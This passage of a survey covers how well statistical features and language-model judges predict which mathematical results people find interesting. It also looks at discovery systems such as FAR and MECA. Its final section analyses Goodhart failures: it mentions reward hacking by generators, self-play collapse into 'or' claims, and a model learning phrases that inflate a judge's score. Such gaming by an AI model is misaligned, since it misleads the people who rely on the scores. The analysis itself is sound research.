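| Metamath, other names | 1,317 | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| Metamath, textbook citation | 2,285 | 0.547 | 0.580 |
| HOL Light, list of 100 theorems | 27 | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 55 | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| HOL Light, other names | 90 | 0.536 | 0.741 |

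Mathlib's weights work well for Metamath's list of 100 theorems and for results named after a person in both libraries. Gangloff takes this as evidence that part of interestingness goes beyond one community's habits. But the list of 100 theorems is the same in all three libraries, and theorems like Sylow's have the same name everywhere. The test therefore largely shows that the weights can identify the same famous theorems in a different formal language. It is weaker evidence that separate communities would make the same choices independently.

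The weights fail on the results with other names. In Metamath, most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and Mathlib's weights rank them below unnamed theorems. A law like n + m = m + n has a short proof and depends on little else in the library, but mathematicians still named it, and a measure based on how many other proofs it shortens would score it highly.

Research papers are a harder test. Gangloff collected 384,000 results from 20,144 papers posted between 2010 and 2018, and tried to predict which theorems, propositions and corollaries appeared in the papers' introductions. A predictor using only features of the statement had an AUROC of 0.529, barely better than chance. One using features of the proof reached 0.626, and the judge reached 0.669.

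The drop has at least two causes. An ordinary proof leaves most of what it depends on unstated, so the most useful features are missing. The comparison is also stricter, because it is between results from the same paper that the author already thought worth calling a theorem or proposition.

### Predicting later choices

A theorem can look important in today's library because people have since reorganised it around that theorem. To rule this out, Gangloff chose four dates between January 2024 and July 2025, fitted the weights to Mathlib's lists as they stood on each date, and ranked the theorems not yet on them. The fitted score predicted later additions with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.85, and the judge did so with an AUROC between 0.845 and 0.891. The fitted score did just as well on theorems whose text had not changed since the earlier date.

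This is less impressive as a forecast than it sounds. The additions the judge rated highest include Roth's theorem and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, which were famous long before curators added them to a list in Mathlib. Gangloff accepts that the test predicts curators' choices more than the direction of mathematics.

Citations come closer to testing what researchers later need. Gangloff searched later papers for references to a specific result, such as "Theorem 3.2" of an earlier paper, and found 4,244 papers with both cited and uncited results. The features predicted which results later authors cited with an AUROC of 0.569, and adding the judge raised this to 0.601. A much simpler rule, based on whether the result appears in the introduction and on its label (theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma), reached 0.625.

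Adding the features and the judge to that rule improves it by 0.025, so they contain some information that the author's presentation does not. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because Gangloff had to guess how each paper numbered its results. On held-out references, the guess pointed to the right kind of result 64 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent by chance.

A judge might also succeed because it had read the papers during training. Gangloff checked this with 1,418 papers posted after the study's models were released. The judge scored 0.702 on these papers and 0.674 on older ones, while the features scored 0.590 and 0.526. Gangloff attributes the higher scores on newer papers to more complete source files. Memory of individual papers therefore can't explain the results, although general knowledge of which topics matter still could.

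### Definitions have to prove their worth

For theorems, adding later usage to the ex-ante features changes the AUROC by at most 0.003 on any of the three records. Usage has some predictive value alone, but the other features already cover it. A discovery program would therefore gain little from waiting to see who uses a theorem before predicting whether people will single it out.

The results differ for definitions. Mathlib's files also list main definitions, which make up 2,735 of the 43,306 definitions that people wrote. Usage predicts which ones are listed with an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.609 for the ex-ante features and 0.549 for the judge. Weights that Gangloff fitted to theorems had an AUROC of 0.522 on definitions.

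A program could cope with this if it could tell in advance which definitions people would use. Gangloff tested whether this can be predicted, using 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024. Once current use is taken into account, a definition's ex-ante features don't help predict whether it will be among the most used later. They might help very slightly to predict which definitions' use will grow fastest, but the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. As with the prime numbers and the numbers that contain a 7, one apparently has to see what people can do with a definition. Gangloff suggests that a program should keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use.

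### Close variants of the same theorem

A discovery program such as LeanConjecturer often has to choose between several versions of one theorem. For n + m = m + n, the alternatives might include a special case (n + 3 = 3 + n), a weaker claim (n + m is at most m + n), a trivial rewording (n + m + 0 = m + n) and a generalisation to other kinds of numbers.

Gangloff had a language model write variants of these four types for theorems that people had singled out, and kept the ones that a prover could prove. This gave 1,467 groups, typically with six candidates. Gangloff then fitted new weights to pairs of real theorems and variants from a separate set, and tested how often the score put the real theorem first:

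| What ranks the candidates | Real theorem ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 21% |
| Judge | 34% |
| All features | 55% |
| Surprisal given the preceding text of the file | 54% |
| All features except those that use the preceding text | 33% |

The features do much better than the judge, but nearly all of their success comes from how predictable the statement is given the text before it in the Mathlib file. Whoever wrote that text knew which theorem was coming and was preparing for it, so the feature contains information about the answer. Gangloff confirmed this by placing both the theorem and an ordinary lemma after the text that leads up to the theorem. The theorem was more predictable than the lemma in 70 percent of pairs, compared with 54 percent when each statement followed its own text.

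Without the hint, the real theorem comes first in 33 percent of groups. This is better than chance, but even this advantage seems to come from how the language model writes variants. To test this, Gangloff also removed the features that count a statement's arguments, then fitted the weights to three types of variant and tested them on the fourth. The real theorem scored higher in 55 percent of pairs when the fourth type was weaker claims, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure was 56 percent for generalisations and only 16 percent for special cases.

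Statement length is a likely cause. Weaker claims and generalisations tend to be longer than the original theorem, so a score fitted to them can succeed by ranking shorter statements higher. Special cases are often shorter than the original, and ranking by length then picks the wrong statement.

The features' high AUROCs in the main experiment seem to come in large part from telling substantial theorems from minor ones. In that experiment, each theorem that people had singled out was paired with another from anywhere in the subfield, and the features ranked the singled-out theorem higher in 78 to 83 percent of pairs. In a related test, Gangloff compared singled-out theorems with ordinary lemmas, mostly from the same file and of similar size. The features ranked the singled-out theorem higher in about 60 percent of these pairs, and the judge did so in 65 percent. Filtering out minor results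 is useful in a library full of helper lemmas, but it is only a first step towards choosing between two theorems of similar weight.

### How much the records can show

The records are themselves only proxies for interest. For example, a result by a well-known mathematician may get more citations than an equally interesting one by somebody less well known. Gangloff argues that different records have different distortions, so a pattern that appears in all the records is unlikely to come from any one distortion. This is reasonable, but the records could still share a bias, such as a preference for classical results.

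Documentation conventions also affect which theorems count. The Lean community's *Documentation style* makes the list of main statements at the top of a file optional, so an important theorem can go unmarked because its author described it elsewhere. The guide also requires a note for every major theorem, and the search for named theorems covers only these notes. When Gangloff restricted the comparison to theorems with notes, the AUROCs fell by 0.05 to 0.08, although the main conclusions held.

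The list of 100 theorems has limited authority. Freek Wiedijk, who tracks formal proofs of the theorems on the page *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, did not choose them. He calls the list "rather arbitrary" and most of its theorems rather elementary. The list dates from 1999 and includes the divisibility rule for 3, but not Stokes' theorem or the Yoneda lemma, both central to modern mathematics.

Both judges, Qwen2.5-32B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B that Gangloff used as a check, are also from 2024 and far weaker than current models. The finding that a handful of features can match a language model may not hold for a newer judge. The two judges' ratings have a rank correlation of 0.895, so Llama's add little independent evidence.

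Newer models can still predict a community's decisions poorly. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether AI systems could tell which proposed additions to Mathlib were ready for the library. All the additions passed Lean's checks, but some were never accepted or needed revision first. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, correctly classified 92 percent of the accepted versions but only 12 percent of the others, a balanced accuracy of 52 percent, where guessing gives 50. The task tests whether code is ready for a shared library, not whether the mathematics is interesting, but it shows that approving nearly everything can look like good judgement if one counts only the accepted items.

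The most important limitation for discovery programs is that people chose what went into the library. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* asks whether material is typically taught or studied in a mathematics department and whether it matches the maintainers' interests. It allows contributors to use AI if they disclose it and understand the result, but says that AI-written code fell far short of Mathlib's standards as of March 2026. Somebody therefore thought even the unmarked theorems in Gangloff's comparison were worth keeping. The main experiment contains few arbitrary facts, such as the product of two large numbers, and no theorems from a program designed to score well. The features did worst on the variants, which are the only statements in the study that Gangloff had a machine write.

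A natural next test would use a library partly written by machines. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of formal mathematics that accepts AI-generated projects and uses AI agents for maintenance. Weights from Mathlib might not carry over to this archive, because they favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, and Aryal found that machine-written proofs often repeat arguments they could have reused. Lean Pool's agents also regularly shorten the code, so a theorem's score under Gangloff's features could change even though the theorem stayed the same.

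## Can language models judge mathematical interest?

Given only the statements, Gangloff's language-model judge was about as good as fifteen measured features at predicting which Mathlib theorems people single out. Because it needs only a statement, a judge like this can also rate conjectures. Several discovery systems now use language models to select which results a person sees, so it matters whether the models' ratings match those of mathematicians, and whether they still match for machine-written statements.

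### Ratings, comparisons and referees

The simplest method is to ask the model for a numerical rating. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, had models rate the interest of contest problems from 0 to 100. This method needs only one answer per item, but a model may give nearly everything the same mark. If 500 of 600 conjectures get 8 out of 10, the ratings don't help someone who has time to study only twenty decide which of those 500 to choose.

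Showing the model two conjectures at once forces it to choose the more interesting one. Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so careful experimenters ask twice, reversing the order the second time. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, count a preference only if the judge picks the same conjecture both times, and otherwise record a tie. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first option would produce only ties, and one that guesses at random would tie half the time. Comparing every pair takes many questions, since 600 conjectures form 179,700 pairs, but one can estimate a ranking from a sample of them.

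A referee agent does more work on each conjecture. The referees in Kambhamettu and colleagues' experiment can search the literature and run computations, and they grade a conjecture on clarity, correctness, novelty, difficulty and significance. The instructions require a referee to name the closest earlier results and explain how the conjecture goes beyond each one before calling it new. Before calling it significant, the referee must explain what people would learn from settling it. A referee without such evidence is supposed to answer that it cannot assess the point.

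The referee also lists objections and marks each as blocking, major or minor. An objection that the conjecture is false, already known or routine is normally blocking, while an objection that it is easy may be only minor. A model from another company then checks every blocking or major objection. The conjecture fails if a blocking objection survives this check, needs revision if only a major one does, and otherwise passes.

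These rules let a reader check much of the assessment, for example by looking up a cited theorem or verifying a counterexample. The model's judgment of whether the expected lesson is worth learning is still subjective, and researchers can test it only by comparing it with people's judgments.

### Agreement with people on contest problems

Mishra and colleagues recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through Prolific, a website for research studies. They took eight problems from the AMC, a series of American school contests, and wrote a variant of each, for example by changing the size of the numbers or adding a step. They added two control problems, for a total of 18. Each person saw ten problems, thought about each for at least a minute, and rated its interest and difficulty. The researchers excluded anyone who rated the interest of one control, "What is 28 + 13?", above 90.

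They then collected ratings from 12 language models, asking each model 20 times, and compared the model's average for each problem with the participants' average. Their measure was R², the square of the correlation, which is 0 when two sets of ratings have no linear relationship and 1 when it is perfect. The models' R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. Between two random halves of the participants it was 0.72, so the best models predicted the average rating about as well as other people did. (A model can exceed 0.72 without being better than people, because it is compared with the average of all the participants, which is less noisy than the average of half.)

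The closest agreement came from Mistral's models, including Mistral 7B, a small model first released in 2023. All 12 models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025.

The test was also fairly lenient. Any model that recognises 28 + 13 as dull gets some credit, and with 18 problems, a few easy distinctions like this can account for much of the agreement. The participants were not research mathematicians either, and a contest problem can be fun to solve even if its answer is unimportant.

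The models' interest ratings also tracked their difficulty ratings more closely than people's did. For a typical participant, the R² between the two ratings was 0.47. For the reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, it was about 0.9 or higher, and only two of the other models were below 0.8. A judge whose interest ratings nearly duplicate its difficulty ratings adds little to the success rates that self-play systems already use. But Gangloff's judge can't have been measuring only difficulty, because it predicted people's choices in Mathlib far better than a prover's failures did.

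Reasoning models tended to write longer chains of reasoning before giving a contest problem a high rating. This pattern disappeared on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which weakens the case for using reasoning length as another proxy for interest.

### The spread of opinions, and the reasons for them

Two sets of ratings can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose half the participants rate a problem 20 and the other half rate it 80, while a model always rates it 50. Both averages are 50, but the model's ratings don't reflect the participants' disagreement. Mishra and colleagues therefore also calculated the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it is 30.

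The distance between two halves of the participants averaged 9.5. Mistral 7B was the closest single model to the participants, at 12.4, while GPT-5 was at 21.2 and OpenAI's o3 was at 21.9. Pooling the answers of o3 and three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1, and pools chosen using some of the problems did about as well on the rest. Adding more models tended to increase the distance.

The opinions in a pool could have the right spread and still be wrong. Some of the variation in a small model's answers may be noise that changes each time the model is asked, whereas the differences Gangloff found between authors' tastes partly persist. A program serving a particular mathematician would need to identify which pooled opinions resemble that person's.

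The models were also poor at reproducing people's reasons for finding a problem interesting. At the 2024 IMO, 48 contestants rated how much various factors, such as a simple and elegant statement, help make a problem interesting. For every factor, their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Mishra and colleagues asked each model the same questions 50 times, but most models gave only one or two of the four possible answers for each factor. Only two Mistral models matched the contestants' answers well.

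The most worrying result for a discovery program is that models could not reliably tell which model-written problems people would find interesting. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 contest problems, removed the invalid ones by hand, and showed some of the rest to 30 new participants, who did not know where the problems came from. The participants found some of the problems interesting, giving average ratings of about 59 to 63, with no significant difference between the three models that wrote them. The best model judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.336 with the participants' ratings (R² of about 0.11), which was not significantly different from zero. A model's agreement with people on human-written problems did not predict its agreement with them on model-written ones.

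Part of this drop may have occurred because the judges had to make finer distinctions. The models had tried to make every problem interesting, and the set contained nothing as dull as 28 + 13. But a judge would also have to make fine distinctions in a discovery program that has already discarded the obvious trivia. Gangloff's judge had similar trouble with close variants of real theorems.

### Comparing new research conjectures

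Kambhamettu and colleagues used much newer models to judge research conjectures. They tested whether an agent proposes better conjectures if it first records how earlier theorems build on one another. The record is a graph. Each node gives a theorem's setting, assumptions and conclusion, and each arrow between two theorems describes what the later one changed and the idea that made the change possible.

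The experiment started from 30 papers. For each one, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 built a graph by following citations and then proposed a conjecture. A second agent, called the unconstrained baseline, had the same model, budget and tools for finding papers, but could use any method to propose its conjecture.

One of the papers is about Wythoff Nim, a game with two piles of tokens. On each turn, a player takes any number of tokens from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. A player who must move from piles of 1 and 2, 3 and 5, or 4 and 7 will lose against perfect play. The paper proves that if one relabels finitely many positions as wins or losses, the losing positions eventually follow nearly the same pattern as before, shifted by a whole number.

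Both agents asked whether this also holds for a family of related games and found that whole-number shifts did not fit their computations. The baseline agent went back to the original game, tested 406 relabellings of rectangular blocks, and proposed a refinement of the known result. The other agent followed citations to a 2009 paper in which a fractional shift had worked for some relabellings. It conjectured a formula covering every finite relabelling of every game in the family, and the judges preferred this conjecture.

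The judges were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. They saw each pair of conjectures and the referees' findings, and chose the conjecture that could contribute more to the field. In the table, the first row counts only choices that were the same in both orders of the pair (out of 90), and the other rows count each order separately (out of 180). The percentages exclude ties.

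| Criterion | Chose the graph agent's conjecture | Chose the baseline's | Graph agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 50 | 29 | 63% |
| Significance | 103 | 54 | 66% |
| Ambition | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Insight | 96 | 57 | 63% |
| Novelty | 59 | 43 | 58% |
| Clarity | 16 | 19 | 46% |
| Plausibility | 39 | 84 | 32% |

Only 11 of the 90 overall judgements were ties, whereas random guessing would produce 45 on average. The judges' choices therefore depended on something in the conjectures or the referees' findings, though not necessarily on mathematical interest.

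The evidence that the graphs helped is weaker than the first row suggests. The overall preference is statistically significant (p = 0.02) if one treats the 79 untied judgements as independent. But three judges who read the same pair will often agree for the same reasons, so their judgements are not independent. When Kambhamettu and colleagues counted each paper once, the preference was still 63 percent, but p rose to 0.13. If the graphs made no difference, a difference at least this large would occur about 13 percent of the time. The results for significance and plausibility also fell short of the usual threshold, with p = 0.07 for each.

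Making a conjecture more general may both raise its significance and lower its plausibility. People would learn more from a formula for a whole family of games than from one for a single game, but it could also fail in more cases. How much plausibility to give up for ambition depends on what the reader wants. Someone with a month to spend on a proof might prefer the safer conjecture, while someone who can easily search for counterexamples might prefer the bolder one.

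To check the judges, a mathematician who had written 12 of the 30 papers compared the conjectures for those papers without knowing which agent had produced them. The mathematician preferred the graph agent's conjecture for 8 papers and agreed with the majority of the judges on 9. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0.47:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

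Observed agreement was 0.75 and kappa was 0.47, which implies that the agreement expected by chance was about 0.53. A kappa of 0.47 is usually called moderate, but 12 papers are too few to measure it precisely. Someone choosing by coin toss would agree with the majority on at least 9 of 12 papers about 7 percent of the time. The result also reflects one person's taste, and another expert in the same field might have chosen differently.

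### Choosing what mathematicians read

A judge that is only moderately reliable could still save time by discarding results that few people would want to read. FAR, a system that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues describe in *The Problem Is the Problem* (2026), works on this principle. It searches papers for open problems, tries to solve them and selects a few of the results for mathematicians. The news site Techno-Science gives these figures for a trial in combinatorics:

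| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers at the start | 51,110 |
| Papers in the chosen field | 5,245 |
| Conjectures and possible open problems found in them | 6,453 |
| Problems kept after a check that they were still open | 4,717 |
| Answers that FAR presented as new | 1,050 |
| Answers that checking agents accepted | 598 |
| Results selected as interesting enough for mathematicians | 77 |

After the checking agents accept an answer, the last filter assesses whether it deserves a mathematician's attention. This filter removes 87 percent of the accepted answers, so it has more influence on what people see than the correctness checks do. Techno-Science describes the filter's purpose but doesn't give its criteria.

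The researchers examined 15 results that they considered particularly interesting. All were correct, although somebody had obtained one of them a few months earlier and the automated searches had missed it. This is good evidence that FAR can find correct results that its creators consider worth reading. It is weaker evidence of how well the last filter judges interest, because the researchers chose the 15 themselves. To measure that, mathematicians would have to read random samples of the 77 selected results and the 521 rejected ones, without knowing which were which.

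FAR takes its questions from papers, so a human author has usually thought each one worth asking. MECA (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates its own conjectures and uses critic agents to judge whether they are valuable. Each proposal starts from the closest known result and has to go beyond it, for example by removing an assumption or finding a sharper bound. New terminology, an arbitrary extra parameter or a routine corollary doesn't count. A critic that applied this rule properly would reject most of the slight variations that LeanConjecturer produces.

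MECA then looks for arguments that would prove or refute part of the conjecture, and records what each requires, what it establishes and what is still missing. In one example, the aim is to show that two versions of an optimisation step end up close together. A short argument proves this as long as both results stay inside a region where certain estimates hold. The gap is proving that they do. MECA looks for conjectures with some real support of this kind and one to three precise gaps. If the arguments seem to settle the whole conjecture, MECA sends it for checking and no longer treats it as open.

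Before MECA accepts a conjecture, an agent called the Final Challenger reviews it without seeing the supporting arguments or the history of revisions. The agent checks again whether the conjecture adds anything to the sources and looks for an easy proof or counterexample. Hiding the history should make the agent less likely to accept a conjecture just because earlier agents put a lot of work into it.

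Long and colleagues first tested whether MECA could rediscover published results. They chose 20 papers from after 2023 and, for each one, gave MECA seven related earlier papers with identifying details removed. An evaluator picked the generated conjecture closest to the hidden result and scored the match out of 100. MECA averaged 69.0, and a baseline that drafted conjectures and revised them five times averaged 48.0. The largest difference was in recovering the central claim, where MECA scored 21 out of 30 and the baseline 15.

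A published advance is a reasonable stand-in for a conjecture worth pursuing. But the seven papers for each target covered its setting, earlier results and known limitations, so much of the work of choosing a topic was already done. A higher score shows that the whole system came closer to the target, but not that the critics' judgements of value helped, since MECA differs from the baseline in many other ways.

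The second test gave an automated prover called QED five hours for each of 100 MECA conjectures. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. Long and colleagues attribute 44 of the 54 to technical difficulty and the other ten to defects such as missing assumptions or ambiguous wording. This suggests that most of the conjectures are precise and that many are hard, but arbitrary statements about arithmetic can also be precise and hard. Neither test compares the critics' opinions with those of mathematicians.

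### Could the judges be rewarding the wrong things?

A language model may rate a statement highly because it is famous rather than interesting, since training data contains far more about celebrated theorems than obscure ones. Gangloff thought general knowledge of what people teach had helped the judge, but ruled out memory of individual papers as the explanation. In Mishra and colleagues' first study, eight of the 18 problems were newly written variants, so those exact problems could not have been in the models' training data. But the variants were close to published problems, and agreement fell sharply on the model-written ones. This drop would be expected if familiarity had helped, though the narrower range of problems could also explain it.

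A judge could favour a conjecture that an agent has just invented because its subject is fashionable, even though the conjecture itself cannot already be well known. Kambhamettu and colleagues' design largely avoids this problem because both conjectures in a pair start from the same paper. A system that ranks conjectures from different fields would not have this protection.

Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may also favour certain writing styles or conjectures that merely sound ambitious. They therefore required every statement to follow the same format and stay under 300 words. The referees saw only the statement, not the agent's argument for why it was worth working on. The judges called 145 of the 180 comparisons ties on clarity, so the graph agent probably didn't win by writing more clearly.

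The format can't remove every effect of wording, because a phrase like "for every game in the family" both sounds grander and makes a stronger claim. To separate the effect of wording from that of the claim's strength, researchers could write each conjecture in plain and impressive versions and see whether the judges' choices change. A judge of mathematical content should give the same answer for both.

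A third concern is that the generator and the judge may share a bias. The agents in the graph experiment and one of the three judges were Claude models, so that judge might prefer conjectures written in a familiar way. Such a preference can't easily explain the result, because the same Claude model wrote both conjectures in every pair. All three judges also favoured the graph agent by similar margins (17 to 9, 17 to 10 and 16 to 10).

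A taste shared by models from different companies is harder to rule out. These companies train their models on much of the same text, so all three models might, for example, overvalue sweeping generalisations. If they do, adding a fourth model would make the result look more certain without making it more accurate. The best safeguard is to compare the models' judgments with people's, but so far Kambhamettu and colleagues have only one expert's opinion on 12 papers.

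The last objection applies when a system uses the judge's verdict to improve its output. In the graph experiment, each agent submitted one conjecture per paper and received no scores from the judges, so it could not learn which conjectures scored well. MECA's agents revise a conjecture in response to criticism and may resubmit it. Suppose a critic wrongly accepts a dull conjecture 5 percent of the time, and its errors on successive versions are independent. A system that submits 20 dull versions then has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

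Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A critic that detects the fault in the first version may reject all 20, while one that consistently misses a kind of fault may accept every version that has it. A fresh reviewer such as the Final Challenger should catch some of these mistakes, unless it misses the same kind of fault. The Guide in Bailey and colleagues' self-play system kept a conjecturer's output from becoming convoluted, but only after people had specified which faults it should look for.

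Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest eventually training conjecture generators on several kinds of feedback, including counterexample searches, proof attempts, novelty checks and experts' preferences. They expect the difficulty to be balancing these signals, since rewarding only provability may produce routine consequences of known theorems, while rewarding only ambition may produce implausible claims.

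## Why does optimising a proxy produce trivial or unnatural results?

A proxy can fail under optimisation in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They describe someone who cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy, and keeps whatever scores above a cut-off. A discovery program is in this position, with interestingness as the goal.

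### Chance errors in the score

Regressional failure affects every imperfect proxy. If a score is the sum of a statement's interestingness and a random error, the top-scoring statements tend to be more interesting but also to have large positive errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people may be better players on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player.

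Gangloff's score, fitted to fifteen features, has an AUROC of 0.783 on Mathlib's main results. Suppose a program has produced a million statements, 1 in 1,000 is interesting, and the scores of interesting and dull statements follow normal distributions with the same spread. At that AUROC, the average interesting statement scores about 1.11 standard deviations higher than the average dull one.

A cut-off that lets 1 percent of dull statements pass is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. It is only 1.22 standard deviations above the average for interesting statements, so about 11 percent of those pass. The program then keeps 9,990 dull statements and 111 interesting ones, or about 10,100 in total.

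The share of interesting statements has risen from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, but 99 percent of what remains is dull. The program has also discarded 889 of the 1,000 interesting statements. A much stricter cut-off, which only 1 in 10,000 dull statements pass, leaves about 104 statements, of which four or five are interesting. Most of the remaining statements are dull because interesting ones are rare to begin with, not because the program has exploited a flaw in the score. If a program generates statements blindly, fewer than 1 in 1,000 may be interesting.

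*Embedded Agency* suggests correcting for regressional errors with Bayes' rule, which here means discounting high scores. If errors account for a quarter of the variance in normally distributed scores, a statement's expected interest is only three quarters as far above average as its score. This correction makes expectations more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged, because it shrinks every score towards the average by the same proportion. The order changes only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, proof length is probably a noisier sign of interest when a machine wrote the proof, so a program could discount those scores more.

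### Statements that no person would write

In extremal failure, very high scores occur mainly in unusual conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built to measure. A relation between its readings and storm damage that was learned in ordinary weather would be wrong in a hurricane.

Optimising the proof/statement ratio can produce trivial results. The ratio predicts moderately well what people single out, but that success was measured on theorems that people chose to write. A program searching for high ratios could fill the top of its ranking with theorems that people don't write, such as a separate theorem for each k that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols.

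Aksenov and colleagues give a reason to expect many such families. They infer from their models and from Mathlib that human mathematics grows only polynomially with length, while the whole of formal mathematics grows exponentially. As an invented example, suppose there were n¹⁰ human-style statements of length n and 2ⁿ provable ones. About one provable statement in 10¹⁰ would be human-style at length 100, and about one in 10³⁷ at length 200. A search that drifts towards longer statements would therefore leave human mathematics quickly unless something constrained it.

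A family of high-scoring dull statements also changes the effect of a strict cut-off. Suppose that 999 of the dull statements in the earlier illustration belong to a family that scores above any cut-off:

| Share of other dull statements that pass | Interesting statements kept | Interesting share without the family | Interesting share with the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 111 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
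| 1 in 1,000 | 24 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 or 5 | 4.3% | 0.4% |

With the family present, a stricter cut-off helps at first and then does harm, because it removes interesting statements but never removes the family.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study the same rise and fall when a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true quality of that answer changes direction at most once as n grows.

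Whether quality eventually falls depends on how common very large errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that if the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the errors, stricter selection keeps improving the goal. The correlation between score and goal among the selected items falls to zero, but they call this case benign because the goal still improves.

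Errors that follow a power law are worse, because enormous errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if the errors have a thicker tail than the goal, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. In one version, doubling an already high cut-off reduces the expected goal to about a quarter of its previous value.

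The assumption of normally distributed errors is doubtful for mathematics, since the proof/statement ratio has no upper limit. Gangloff's score avoids part of the problem by using percentiles, so a ratio of a billion counts for no more than the highest ordinary ratio in the same subfield and can't outweigh all the other features. But a large enough family of dull theorems could still fill the top percentiles.

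### Raising the score directly

Causal failure happens when changing the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher changes students' grades, which does not add to what they have learned. In a less obvious example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative.

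Counting how often a lemma is used is open to this failure. People writing a library use a lemma when it saves them work. A program that writes its own proofs can begin each one by replacing n with n + 0, then use the lemma n + 0 = n to change it back. The count accurately rises with every proof, but the lemma is no more useful than before.

Low surprisal, which tends to accompany fame, could fail as a proxy in a similar way. A program could lower a statement's surprisal by imitating textbook phrasing without making the statement more important.

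In adversarial failure, another agent responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the possibly apocryphal story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras for the reward. They call this a cobra effect. Difficulty rewards in self-play have the same structure, because the designers want useful problems but reward hard ones.

In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the collapse into claims joined with "or" began only after about four million model outputs. They say they saw it because they trained for longer than earlier studies had. A reward can therefore seem to work in a short trial and fail later.

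*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models of 2022 as too weak to manipulate a proxy strategically, and so unlikely to produce adversarial effects. But a cobra effect can occur without a strategy. Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic had no strategy, and training reinforces any behaviour that happens to raise the reward. A more capable model could also manipulate the proxy deliberately, for instance by working out which phrases raise its score from a language-model judge.

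### What counts as trivial or unnatural

A result is trivial if its readers already know it or can see at once that it is true. For someone who knows that n + m = m + n, trivial results include restatements such as n + m + 0 = m + n and special cases such as n + 3 = 3 + n. A result is unnatural if nobody would have a reason to state it in that form. "If n is greater than 17, then n + m = m + n" is unnatural as well as trivial, because it has a needless hypothesis and an arbitrary constant.

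Trivial and unnatural results can both be hard to prove. Examples include statements about proofs of 0 = 1, which are puzzles encoded in numbers, and Minimo's disguised form of e = e.

The form of a statement also doesn't determine whether it is interesting. Gangloff points out that a reformulation with no new facts may still be valuable because it shortens many proofs. A new generalisation may be dull because its proof is a routine adaptation of the old one.

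The table lists the kind of result each proxy tends to reward when a program optimises it. The last row is a suspicion that nobody has tested properly.

| Proxy | Results it rewards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Special cases, needless hypotheses, routine generalisations | If n > 17, then n + m = m + n |
| High surprisal | Arbitrary constants | The product of two five-digit numbers |
| Low surprisal | Restatements of famous results | Euclid's theorem on primes, reworded |
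| Proof/statement ratio | Long calculations, encoded puzzles | There are 78,498 primes below one million |
| Reductive compression | Special cases about elaborate objects | Zero is infinitesimal in the hyperreals |
| Reuse | Basic facts, needless citations | n + 0 = n |
| Difficulty | Padding, claims joined with "or" | "A or B or C", where only B is true |
| Language-model judge | Sweeping claims about fashionable subjects | A formula "for every game in the family" |

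Some dull statements, such as long calculations with arbitrary answers, score well on several proxies. Gangloff's combined features do not reliably filter them out, because those features barely beat chance at distinguishing real theorems from close variants.

### Combining proxies

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same goal, because their errors may partly cancel out. In the illustration without the dull family, the program could average two scores with independent errors, each with an AUROC of 0.783. If the cut-off lets through 1 in 10,000 dull statements, about 16 of the 116 statements the program keeps are interesting. With one score and an equally strict cut-off, four or five of the 104 it kept were interesting.

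Real proxies make many of the same errors, so the gain from combining them is usually smaller. Adding a language-model judge to Gangloff's features raises the AUROC only to 0.813. In the illustration with the 1-in-100 cut-off, this would raise the number of interesting statements selected from 111 to about 140, but more than 98 percent of the selection would still be dull.

Averaging also does little to prevent extremal failure, because a high enough value on one score can offset a poor value on the other. If the 999 family members have extreme values on one score, they are all selected, and the interesting share of the selection falls from 13.5 to 1.4 percent.

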